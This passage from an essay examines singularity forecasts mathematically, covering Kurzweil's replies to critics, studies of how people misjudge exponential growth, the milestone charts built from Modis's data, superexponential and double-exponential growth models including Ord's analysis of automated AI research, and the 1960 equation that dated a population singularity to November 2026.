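Kurzweil (2006) replied to Kelly in May of that year with *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He concedes that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but maintains that growth is "nonetheless explosive once the curve reaches transformative levels". His example is the Arpanet, the research network that preceded the internet. Only a few thousand scientists cared when it grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, and then to 40,000 and 80,000. Ten years later the internet went from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million. The two periods of growth look identical on a logarithmic plot, but the later one changed daily life for a great many people.

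This is a good answer to the claim that no part of the curve can matter more than another. The first three doublings added 70,000 nodes and the later three added 70 million. Those additions matter in relation to the world's population, which hardly changed by comparison. A network of 80,000 nodes can't reach most households in even one large city. But the date of the change again depends on an outside standard, here the number of nodes a network needs to transform society. A threshold of one million puts the change 6.6 years after the Arpanet had 10,000 nodes, and a threshold of 100 million puts it 13.3 years after.

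A forecast based on a threshold also differs from a knee because its date need not move as time passes. Suppose computers double in power every 18 months and are ten doublings short of some fixed level. They will reach it in 15 years. Three years later they are eight doublings short and will reach it in 12, so the forecast date is unchanged, while a knee read off the chart would now be three years later. In the Edge talk, Kurzweil recalls that he predicted in his 1980s book that machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050, and says he has basically kept to that range. Kelly's image of a mirage that moves with the observer does not fit such a forecast.

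Thresholds have to be estimated, but with exponential growth, even a large error in the estimate changes the date relatively little. If the true threshold is E times the estimate, the date moves by log₂(E) doubling times.

| Error in the threshold | Shift if the doubling time is 1 year | 18 months | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 years | 5 years | 50 years |
| 100-fold | 6.6 years | 10 years | 100 years |
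| 1,000-fold | 10 years | 15 years | 149 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 20 years | 30 years | 299 years |

In the reply, Kurzweil says that four methods of estimating the computation needed to simulate every region of the brain gave answers from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that he uses 10¹⁶ to be conservative. With an 18-month doubling time, computers would reach the highest estimate only ten years after the lowest. If the brain needed a hundred times more than his highest figure, they would reach that threshold ten years later still. To move the date by a century through the threshold alone, his figure would have to be wrong by a factor of about 10²⁰.

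The doubling time is a more serious source of error when the threshold is far away, because a mistake in it is repeated with every doubling still to come. In the Edge talk, Kurzweil puts the combined power of all human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second, says that machines have a millionth of that, and expects them to draw level around 2030. A millionfold gap is twenty doublings. With the 12-month doubling time he gives for computing power in the same talk, machines would have drawn level in about 2021. An 18-month doubling time moves the date ten years later, to 2031. The talk isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the total capacity of the world's machines need not grow at the same rate as the power of one computer.

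A threshold can also have an exact date without marking the event people care about. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011, on a standard test of arithmetic speed. No machine matched human intelligence that year. The 2006 reply stresses that the figure covers only hardware. For the software, Kurzweil expected researchers to work out how the several hundred regions of the brain process information within about twenty years, or by about 2026, and neuroscientists are still far from that. He also accepts that one may extend a trend only after checking that new technologies will sustain it and that it won't level off. Showing that anything important will happen when hardware reaches the threshold therefore requires separate evidence.

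### How people misjudge exponential growth

Kurzweil blames bad forecasts on an "intuitive linear" view of the future, and psychologists have evidence that people do think this way. In the first experiment, published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a rising series of pollution figures and asked them to predict the value for 1979. Ninety percent gave less than half the correct answer. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, the answers fit a simple model well, in which people assume exponential growth but use only a fraction of the true exponent, typically less than a fifth. Someone who uses a fifth of the true exponent to predict eight doublings in a lifetime will expect growth of about threefold instead of 256-fold.

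A list of numbers fits more than one curve, so some people who give low answers to such a question may expect growth to slow down. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, largely avoided this problem by stating how fast the quantity would grow. In March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, they surveyed 227 students in Switzerland, none from mathematics, science or engineering courses. They asked the students to imagine a country with 974 infections and estimate, without a calculator, the number after 30 days. They told one group the daily growth rate and the other the equivalent doubling time.

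| Growth stated as | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who answered too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 9% a day | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |

At 26 percent a day, linear growth would give about 8,600 infections, so the median answer of 15,000 was far closer to a straight line than to the exponential. In the 1975 model, these students answered as if the exponent were about two fifths of its true value, and those given the doubling time as if it were about four fifths. Both groups did better with slower growth, which involved fewer than four doublings instead of ten. Knowing about the bias did not prevent it, since more than 80 percent of each group thought that most other participants had answered too low.

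People also remember recent exponential growth as flatter than it was. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of five days in March 2020. Their average estimates rose almost in a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7 percent. Someone who remembers growth this way will see less of a knee than they would on a chart of the same data.

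These results support Kurzweil's account of why rapid growth takes people by surprise, but not his view that people now are in a special position. In the 1975 model, the size of the error depends on how many doublings lie ahead, not on the level already reached. A person in 1900 would have made the same mistake about the next eight doublings as a person in 2026. We can also learn little from the experiments about whether a linear forecast is foolish in practice. Schonger and Sele told their participants how fast the infections would grow, whereas someone forecasting a technology has to judge whether its growth will continue at all.

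Some ways of presenting growth reduce the error. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people did considerably better with falling series than with rising ones, so a chart of the cost of a calculation should mislead them less than a chart of the calculations that a dollar buys. When Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, the participants extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated noisy exponentials, though the error was smaller on a logarithmic scale. Schonger and Sele's students also made smaller errors when they had a doubling time. Neither a logarithmic plot nor a doubling time gives an exponential a knee, so these presentations also give people no reason to think that the curve turns upward at the present.

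## Why charts of historical milestones always point to the present

One chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book, "Countdown to Singularity", does seem to give people such a reason. It plots major events in the evolution of life and technology, with each event's age in years before the present on the horizontal axis and the number of years until the next event on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic. Agriculture came several thousand years before the wheel, for example, while only a few decades separate the telephone from the computer. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

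### Where the milestones came from

Modis says all the data for the charts in that chapter came from two of his articles. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he gathered 302 dates from thirteen lists of major events, including lists by the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. In his review of Kurzweil's book, he admitted that the lists were not all independent. The biochemist Paul Boyer had sent him one without dates, so Modis supplied them, and another was made up of Modis's own guesses. The remaining lists had heavily influenced both. Only Sagan's list gave dates for the whole span from the Big Bang. Kurzweil then counted an average of thirteen lists as another list and, Modis complains, boasted of 15 independent sources.

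In the lists Modis printed in an appendix, only his own dates nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor to about 1950 and the internet to 1995. The points nearest the present are therefore his guesses, and those points matter most to anyone who wants to extend the line.

To combine the lists, Modis sorted the 302 dates into time buckets that grow wider further back, and took one "canonical" milestone from the cluster in each bucket. He says the choice of buckets was not arbitrary, because the clusters became obvious when he plotted the dates. But if buckets widen in proportion to age and each yields one milestone, the milestones will be spaced roughly in proportion to age, whether or not history accelerated. In the version of the table that Modis published in 2012, each of the 28 milestones is between one and a half and four times as old as the next, except that the 1950 milestone is ten times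 as old as the internet. (The table counts ages from 2000, and the first orangutan has a place on it alongside the Big Bang.)

### How the axis produces the line

On a logarithmic axis of years before the present, equal steps lead from 1,000 years ago to 100, to 10 and to 1. No number of these steps can reach the present, which is at zero years. A straight line that slopes down towards the present can therefore continue forever without passing it, while the gaps between events shrink towards zero. Anyone who extends the line will find that the gaps vanish at the present, because they measured the ages from that date.

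The points also have little room to stray from a line. If the next event has already happened, the gap before it can't be longer than the earlier event's age, so no point can lie above the diagonal where gap equals age. A point lies far below the diagonal only if the next event followed very soon relative to the earlier event's age. If a list has two or three events for every tenfold change in age, the points will usually stay within about a factor of ten of the diagonal, and they will look like a line on a chart that spans nine or ten factors of ten.

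If the events were evenly spaced, with one every 100 million years, all the gaps would be equal and the points would form a horizontal line. The slope of Kurzweil's chart therefore shows that the listed events get closer together towards the present. This could be because history accelerated or because people list more of what happened recently.

Suppose one memorable thing happens to a person every year and, when asked for a list, the person recalls the events from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years ago.

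| Age of the event | Years to the next event listed | Date on a list made in 2026 | Date on a list made in 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 2010 | 1784 |
| 8 | 4 | 2018 | 1792 |
| 4 | 2 | 2022 | 1796 |
| 2 | 1 | 2024 | 1798 |
| 1 | – | 2025 | 1799 |

Each gap is half the event's age, so the points lie exactly on a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, although the events happened at a steady rate. Someone who continues the pattern will expect further events after half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, with infinitely many before the series ends, in 2026 for the first list and in 1800 for the second.

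In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber dated the major breakthroughs in computing to 1623 (the first mechanical calculator), the 1830s (Charles Babbage's program-controlled design), the 1930s (the theory of computation and the first working machines) and 1990 (the World Wide Web). Each gap was about half the one before, so he expected the next radical change by 2015 and a convergence between 2030 and 2040. He then asked whether the acceleration might be a by-product of the way people allocate memory to past events.

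Modis had the same doubt in 2012. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on his list, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he answers that people won't forget the greatest events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six latest milestones, which go back only to the Renaissance. This is a reasonable answer about forgetting, but a compiler can also end up with fewer past milestones by merging events. Modis counts electricity, the telephone, radio, the car and the aeroplane as parts of a single milestone around 1900, whereas the internet shares its milestone only with the sequencing of the human genome. The 2025 list does include social media, as part of the latest milestone.

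The milestones also depend on whose ancestry the list follows. Modis's list narrows from mammals to primates to humans, but someone who followed the ancestry of cattle as closely could fill the same stretch of time with cattle milestones. At the early end of the timeline, Korotayev (2024) describes cosmic evolution as slowing down for a few billion years after the Big Bang in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*. Any such slowdown is invisible in Modis's list because the Big Bang and "associated processes" are a single milestone.

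In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. As a counterexample, he listed Sputnik, the Apollo missions, the space shuttle and some failed Mars missions, from which a pessimist could predict the end of space exploration. He also remembered the 1960s as a time when social change seemed to be approaching a singularity. He wrote that one could have plotted American independence, the Civil War, women's suffrage and the civil rights struggle on an accelerating curve that would have reached its singularity around 1969.

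### Drum's extension and Kurzweil's reply

In September 2005, Kevin Drum, a blogger at the *Washington Monthly* who agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines, noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He extended the line to the previous month and found that inventions as important as the computer should now be arriving about a week apart. He wrote that the singularity should therefore be imminent, not forty years away. The one-week figure depends on where he stopped. If the gaps shrink in proportion to how long ago the inventions appeared, extending the line to the previous day would have put major inventions less than six hours apart.

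Kelly reproduced Drum's version in The Technium and concluded more broadly that any chart of this kind will show a singularity at time zero. He imagines Franklin drawing such a chart in 1800, and he thinks people could have drawn one just as well when cities first appeared.

Kurzweil rejected the extension in an email that Drum published, and again in his reply to Kelly, where he called it "utterly invalid". He says one may extend a straight line only if time is on a linear axis. A logarithmic time axis can't continue into the future. He maintains that the chart is meant only to show that evolution and technology accelerated in the past. He points to a different chart for a trend that one might extend, which is how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and later communication technologies.

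Kurzweil is right about the extension, but this means that the countdown chart has no end date. Moving the same events to a linear time axis would not fix the chart either. In Modis's table, the gap between milestones falls from 901 years to 316 over a period of 901 years, from 316 to 123 over 316 years, and from 123 to 50 over 123 years. These similar percentage falls take less and less time, so on the axes Kurzweil recommends, the points would form a curve that falls ever more steeply.

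Kurzweil's claim about past acceleration may well be true, but the chart is poor evidence for it, because milestones that occurred at a steady rate can produce the same line if they are remembered selectively. Hanson's estimates of world product are better evidence, though the early figures are rough. Refuting the chart also wouldn't refute the 2045 date, because Kurzweil bases that date largely on the growth of computer hardware.

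Kelly is right that the chart can only point to the present, but his example works only if Franklin makes a new list. Suppose major events had really happened in 1002, 1514 and 1770. The gaps are 512 and 256 years, so an observer in 1800 who expected them to keep halving would have predicted gaps of 128 years, 64 years and so on. These add up to 256 years, which puts the end of the series in 2026. Observers in different centuries will calculate the same date if history really does accelerate towards a fixed date, but different dates if they are only remembering recent events better.

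### How to repair the method

One fix is therefore to use calendar dates and estimate from the data where the series ends. Only the latest events help much with that estimate. Modis reprints a list by Richard Coren, who measured ages from the year 2140, making printing 695 years old and digital computing 195. Measuring from 2000 instead would make them 555 and 55. This divides the age of digital computing by about three and a half, but hardly changes the age of the first mammals.

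A rough calculation needs only three dates. If the latest gap is r times the one before, and later gaps keep shrinking at that rate, all future gaps add up to r/(1 − r) times the latest one. The table applies this formula to Modis's milestones, including AI, which he dates to 2023.

| Latest three milestones | Gaps in years | End of the series |
|---|---|---|
| Zero and decimals (560), Renaissance (1461), Industrial Revolution (1777) | 901, 316 | 1948 |
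| Renaissance, Industrial Revolution, modern physics (1900) | 316, 123 | 1978 |
| Industrial Revolution, modern physics, nuclear energy (1950) | 123, 50 | 1984 |
| Modern physics, nuclear energy, internet (1995) | 50, 45 | 2400 |
| Nuclear energy, internet, AI (2023) | 45, 28 | 2069 |

Once the list is fixed, the end date no longer has to coincide with the present. But it still moves, when it should stay the same if history were converging on a date, and three of the five dates have already passed. The calculation is so sensitive that moving the internet milestone by a few years would move the fourth date by centuries.

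The other way to correct the bias is to choose events by a rule, fixed in advance, that does not favour recent ones. A researcher could count each doubling of a measured quantity, such as energy use, as one milestone. Exponential growth would then give equal gaps between milestones, and only faster-than-exponential growth would make the gaps shrink. For inventions, the researcher could compare chronologies published a century apart under the same editorial rules. If the later one lists far fewer events from the nineteenth century, the difference measures how quickly compilers drop older events.

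### Modis's forecasts and how to score them

Modis avoided the logarithmic time axis when he made forecasts in 2002. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all his milestones were equally important, so the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to that time. He plotted the added complexity against the milestone's number in the sequence and fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the rate of growth along an S-curve. He gave the S-curve version a confidence level of 70 percent and the exponential 30 percent.

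The two curves imply different dates. In the exponential fit, the first new milestone comes 13.4 years after the internet milestone, which he dates to 1995, and each later gap is a little less than half the one before. The milestones would arrive in about 2008, 2015 and 2018, and change would become infinite soon after 2022. In the S-curve fit, the first new milestone comes in 2033, 38 years after the internet milestone, and the next two come in 2078 and 2146.

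In 2012, Modis saw no obvious candidate for a milestone since the internet. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* (2020), he reported that none of the three milestones predicted by the exponential curve had appeared. He suggested that the milestone the S-curve predicted for 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Five years later, he decided that AI had arrived as a milestone in 2023, ten years before the S-curve's date and nearly fifteen years after the exponential's.

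The exponential forecast has failed on any reasonable scoring, because change did not become infinite after 2022. The S-curve forecast is much harder to score, because Modis decides what counts as a milestone and when it happened. His 2023 milestone includes social media, which an acquaintance was already urging him to add by 2012. Someone who gave social media its own milestone around 2008 could credit the exponential with an accurate first forecast. Modis had suggested nanotechnology and bioengineering for 2033, but has since moved them to the next cluster, which he expects around 2050.

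The new data are not much more independent than the old. Modis reused Sagan's list, Boyer's list and his own, and added 25 milestones that he got from ChatGPT and then checked. He also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates in the sciences. Two laureates and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions to a list he had shown them.

The peak of Modis's curve has also moved. In 2002, he placed the fastest growth of complexity at milestone 27.89 out of 28, or around 1990. In 2025, with a new list that starts at the domestication of fire, he placed it at about 13.7 out of 14, close to the arrival of AI. Both peaks are near the time he was writing, although he criticised Kurzweil for a knee that depends on the observer. Modis takes the second result as support for the first. But the complexity values rise all the way to the last one he can calculate, and a bell-shaped curve fitted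 to such data will naturally peak near the end or beyond it.

Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, calls the milestone method approximate and intends it mainly as a heuristic. He still expects the cluster around 2050 to add less complexity than AI but more than nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor combined. Under his formula, nobody can calculate how much complexity the 2050 cluster adds until the next milestone, which he expects between 2085 and 2092.

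## Growth faster than exponential, where the equation contains a date

The critics' argument depends on the curve looking the same from every point, and only an exponential does. If the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, the equation for the curve can contain a particular date, and observers in different centuries could all calculate the same one. Someone who expects a singularity can therefore reply that the critics are arguing about the wrong curve. Whether this reply works depends on how the growth rate rises, because some curves that grow faster than every exponential still never reach infinity.

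### The power law and its date

A common model of growth that feeds on itself is the equation dA/dt = kA^r. A is the quantity that grows, such as world population or the capability of AI systems, and dA/dt is its growth speed. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r determines how strongly the speed depends on A. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and the curve is an ordinary exponential with no special date. When r is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, and A goes to infinity in a finite time. If A starts at 1, that time is 1/(k(r − 1)).

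1. Let u = 1/A^(r−1). This starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as A grows.
2. Under the equation, u falls in a straight line, by k(r − 1) every year.
3. So u reaches zero after t* = 1/(k(r − 1)) years, and A goes to infinity at that moment.

The table uses k = 0.1 a year, which means that A starts out growing at 10 percent a year whatever the exponent.

| r | First doubling takes | Each later doubling | Time until infinity |
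|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 years | takes equally long | never |
| 1.01 | 6.9 years | is 0.7% shorter than the last | 1,000 years |
| 1.1 | 6.7 years | is 7% shorter | 100 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | is 29% shorter | 20 years |
| 2 | 5 years | is 50% shorter | 10 years |

A small error in r moves the date a long way. With exponents of 1 and 1.1, the first doubling times differ by less than three months, but only the second curve goes to infinity, after a century. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) noted in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the singularity moves further into the future as the exponent approaches 1 and disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1. He said he was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce one.

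Simple assumptions can produce an exponent of 2. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. He then supposed that computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed. The percentage growth rate of their speed is then proportional to the speed itself, so r is 2.

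Research gets harder as it goes on, and this lowers the exponent. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) describes how several recent models of automated AI research account for this using a theory from the economist Charles Jones. In one version, A is the efficiency of the AI systems doing the research, and the exponent is 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much adding researchers helps, given that they duplicate some of one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.6, the exponent is 1.1 and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If β is 0.8 instead, the exponent is 0.9 and growth is slower than exponential. Getting a date from such a model therefore requires good estimates of both λ and β.

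### Why observers of a hyperbola agree on the date

When r is 2, the solution is the simple hyperbola A = K/(t* − t), where K is a constant and t* − t is the time left. A doubles when the time left halves, so the next doubling takes half the time left, and the latest doubling took as long as the time that remains. An observer who knows that a quantity follows this curve can find the date by adding the length of the latest doubling to the current year.

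In the next table, the hyperbola goes to infinity in 2100. The last column shows the result of wrongly applying the same rule to an exponential that doubles every ten years.

| Year of observation | Latest doubling of the hyperbola | Date from the hyperbola | Date from the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 400 years | 2100 | 1710 |
| 1900 | 200 years | 2100 | 1910 |
| 2000 | 100 years | 2100 | 2010 |
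| 2050 | 50 years | 2100 | 2060 |

Observers of a hyperbola calculate the same date for the singularity even if they live three and a half centuries apart. People who mistake an exponential for a hyperbola always expect the singularity ten years from whenever they make the calculation, which is the mirage Kelly described. If the date keeps moving when a researcher recalculates it from later data, as it did with Modis's milestones, the growth was not hyperbolic, or at least not with the exponent assumed.

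The shape of a hyperbola on a chart is no more informative than that of an exponential. If both put the latest value at the top edge, an observer in 1900 who plots the previous 800 years of this curve and one in 2000 who plots the previous 400 get the same picture. Only the numbers on the time axis distinguish them. The critics are therefore right that nobody should read a date from a steep-looking line, even when the equation contains one.

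An observer who doesn't know the exponent needs to measure at least two doublings to estimate the date, because it depends on how much shorter the second one was. Suppose the latest doubling took 100 years. The remaining time is 100 years if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, about 240 years if each is 29 percent shorter, and about 1,400 years if each is 7 percent shorter. Measurement errors in the early doublings can easily hide the difference between the last two patterns. People have fitted hyperbolas to world population and, more recently, to measurements of AI progress. In both cases, the fitted date depends on the assumed form of the curve.

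### Faster than every exponential, but never infinite

In the power-law equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to infinity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the power law. He replaces kA^r with an unspecified function f(A) and calculates how long the quantity takes to climb. Near a given level A, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these times for every level from the starting value A₀ upwards gives the time needed to reach infinity:

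t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity at a definite date if the integral is finite and f(A) stays positive all the way up, but never does if the integral is infinite. For an exponential, each of the infinitely many doublings takes the same time, so the total time is infinite. For the hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is twice that of the first doubling.

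The equation dA/dt = kA log A lies between these cases. Let k be 0.1 a year, and let A start at 2. The first doubling takes 6.9 years, the next 4.1, the third 2.9 and the hundredth about five weeks. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A therefore never becomes infinite, although it reaches 2^1,000 after 69 years and 2^1,000,000 after 138.

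The solution is A₀^(e^(kt)), a double exponential, whose exponent grows exponentially. It eventually overtakes every exponential. In his post for Princeton CITP, Felten remarked that ordinary superexponential growth does not yield a literal singularity, which is true of the double exponential but false of the power law. A singularity requires the doubling time to shrink to zero fast enough for all future doublings to fit into a finite period.

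A small change to a growth equation can determine whether it reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm in an equation of this type restores the singularity. A researcher also cannot identify the type of equation from the speed of growth at the levels observed so far. With the same k, a quantity that grows at the rate kA log A grows faster than one that grows at the rate kA^1.1 at every level from about 3 to about 3 quadrillion, even though the A log A equation has no singular date.

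In Ord's example of how the A log A form might arise, A is the number of AI researchers. They learn a little from one another, so each one's contribution is proportional to log A, and total progress is proportional to A log A. Ord grants that this form requires narrow conditions, since duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth below it. Economists make a similar complaint about the exponential, which in the power-law family requires r to be exactly 1.

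### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil's own equations belong to this intermediate type. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, he first assumes that computing power is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. This produces an ordinary exponential. He then assumes that the resources people devote to computing also grow exponentially, which produces a double exponential. The extra speed comes entirely from rising investment, so growth would return to an ordinary exponential if spending levelled off.

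Kurzweil's second derivation adds a network effect. He argues that each user of a network of n people gains in proportion to log n, so the whole network is worth n log n. He rejects the better-known estimate of n², from Ethernet's inventor Bob Metcalfe, because doubling the size of the internet increases its value to a given user but does not double it. With n log n, the growth equation gives a double exponential, whereas n² would have given a hyperbola with a singular date. Kurzweil shows in the same appendix that any power above 1 leads to infinity. He prefers the logarithm partly because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world of finite matter and energy. He also says that a double exponential matches the data.

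To make the match, he fits a formula to twentieth-century computers. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

The formula implies a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900 and a little over 14 months in 2000, falling to 8 months in 2045 and 4 months in 2100. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is when the curve crosses a threshold. The curve is smooth there, as it would be at a higher or lower threshold.

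His later figures also cast doubt on the double exponential. The formula implies that the computing power a dollar buys should have grown about 220,000-fold from 2005 to 2023. The growth he reported in 2024 was only 11,200-fold, which means one doubling every sixteen months instead of about every twelve. The doubling time seems to have stopped shrinking. Over these years, the ordinary exponential his critics assume fits his main evidence at least as well as his own equation does.

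### The time one round of improvement takes

All the equations so far assume that each gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a team has to design, train and test a new AI system before that system can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

Suppose that each round takes one year and adds A² to A, and that A starts at 1. After each of the first five years, A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. Stepwise growth is still fast enough that A doubles about every 34 days on average in the fifth year. But only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is finite at every date. The same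 argument works for any rule for how much each round adds, provided the generation time cannot fall below some minimum.

A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite period. Ord proves that one occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly to have a finite total. If each round takes half as long as the last, even adding 1 to A each time is enough. The size of the gains hardly matters, because larger gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

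Ord illustrates this with a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In this model, AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the faster computers halve the time the systems need for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips, computers are 64 times as fast after four years as at the start. Their speed then doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth, although it multiplies speed about 4,000-fold a year.

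Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Some rounds of AI research take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, and others take months, such as improving a model's initial training. An AI system might rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He favours a picture in which growth is exponential at a human pace, then superexponential while automation shortens the rounds, then exponential again but much faster once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally levels off in an S-curve.

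The result has limits, most of which Ord sets out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He classifies curves by what they would do if they continued forever, whereas any real process stops at a finite level. He hopes the distinctions carry over but says nobody can guarantee it. Measurements over a finite period also cannot show which kind of curve a process follows, because slow growth at some levels can be offset by faster growth at levels nobody has reached. An AI system whose monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, from 10 percent to 20 to 30 and so on, never reaches infinity, though an analyst might suspect a hyperbola from the first few figures. The theorem also does not show that automated research would be slow or safe. Ord notes that a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human progress every year. His own expectations do not rest on the theorem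 alone. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that the start of AGI is possibly more than a decade away and that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

### What infinity in a model means

Almost nobody who uses these equations expects anything real to become infinite. Ord says he is not sure that anyone in the field does. If a model gives an infinite population or an infinite amount of computing on a certain date, the model must stop describing reality before then. Physicists likewise treat infinities in their theories as signs that something the theory leaves out must become important.

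Some measures, however, can become infinite. Engineers record the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite if the machine becomes perfectly reliable. Ord points out that the percentage of correct results would then simply reach 100. He thinks the length of task an AI model can complete behaves somewhat like this, so it could go to infinity without the model becoming infinitely intelligent.

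What stops the growth determines how long before the singular date the model fails. Suppose a quantity follows the simple hyperbola and is 100 years from the date. It reaches ten times its present level ten years before the date, a thousand times about five weeks before, and a million times less than an hour before. If only a very high ceiling stops the growth, the singular date is an excellent estimate of when the quantity reaches that ceiling, and even a large error in the ceiling hardly changes the time of the crossing. On an exponential, the same error would move the crossing by several doubling times. A limit on the speed of growth would take effect much earlier. If the quantity can't double in less than five years, the hyperbola fails ten years before the date, at only ten times the present level.

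The equation also doesn't show what happens instead. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) contrasts two readings of such dates. Some researchers take the singularity as proof that growth must slow down first, in which case the date has little to do with the cause of the slowdown. Others, particularly writers on Big History, which combines cosmic, biological and human history, see it as a sign of a coming transition. Supporters of the second reading can easily claim success, because some major event will probably happen within a few years of almost any date. For example, researchers had estimated a singularity in income per person for 2005, and the paper calls its closeness to the 2008 financial crisis essentially a coincidence.

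Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, treat the date of a singularity as marking an abrupt change of regime, and expect the curve to round off before then. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, define a bubble as a price rise that is faster than exponential and therefore cannot continue. It may end in a crash or a substantial correction, which a small disturbance can set off. When Roodman (2020), then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added finite natural resources to a model of explosive growth in the whole economy, output collapsed instead. He concluded that the good fit to past growth suggests that "the human system is unstable" more than that output is destined to rise.

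Curves without a singular date must also fail, but calculating when requires a physical limit. In the epilogue to his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimates that the universe can support at most about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, unless people find a way to use other universes. If his formula for computing power held long enough, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2131. For a hyperbola, a forecaster can calculate the latest possible date of failure from the equation alone.

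## The population singularity dated 13 November 2026

In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois published an equation in which the number of people on Earth became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day. Most forecasts of a singularity are too vague or too distant to check, but this one included a formula and a margin of error, so we can see when and why it went wrong.

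### How the equation gives a date

*Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts from the growth rate per person, the birth rate minus the death rate. If this rate stays constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists often assume that the rate falls as a population grows, because animals compete for food, and this produces an S-curve like that of fruit flies in a milk bottle. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues argue that people are different because they communicate and form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger population then makes a stronger coalition, so the growth rate rises with the number of people.

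1. Let the growth rate per person be proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a constant to be found from the data.
2. The population then grows at a speed proportional to N^(1 + 1/k). This is a power law with an exponent above 1, so it leads to infinity at a finite date.
3. The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where t is the year, K is a constant and t₀ is the date of the singularity.

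The three researchers fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically deviate from the curve by about 7 percent. The margin of error on the date is 5.5 years either way, a range of 2021 to 2032. Because k is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The calculated date, 2026.87, falls in the middle of November, and the researchers chose the 13th, von Foerster's birthday.

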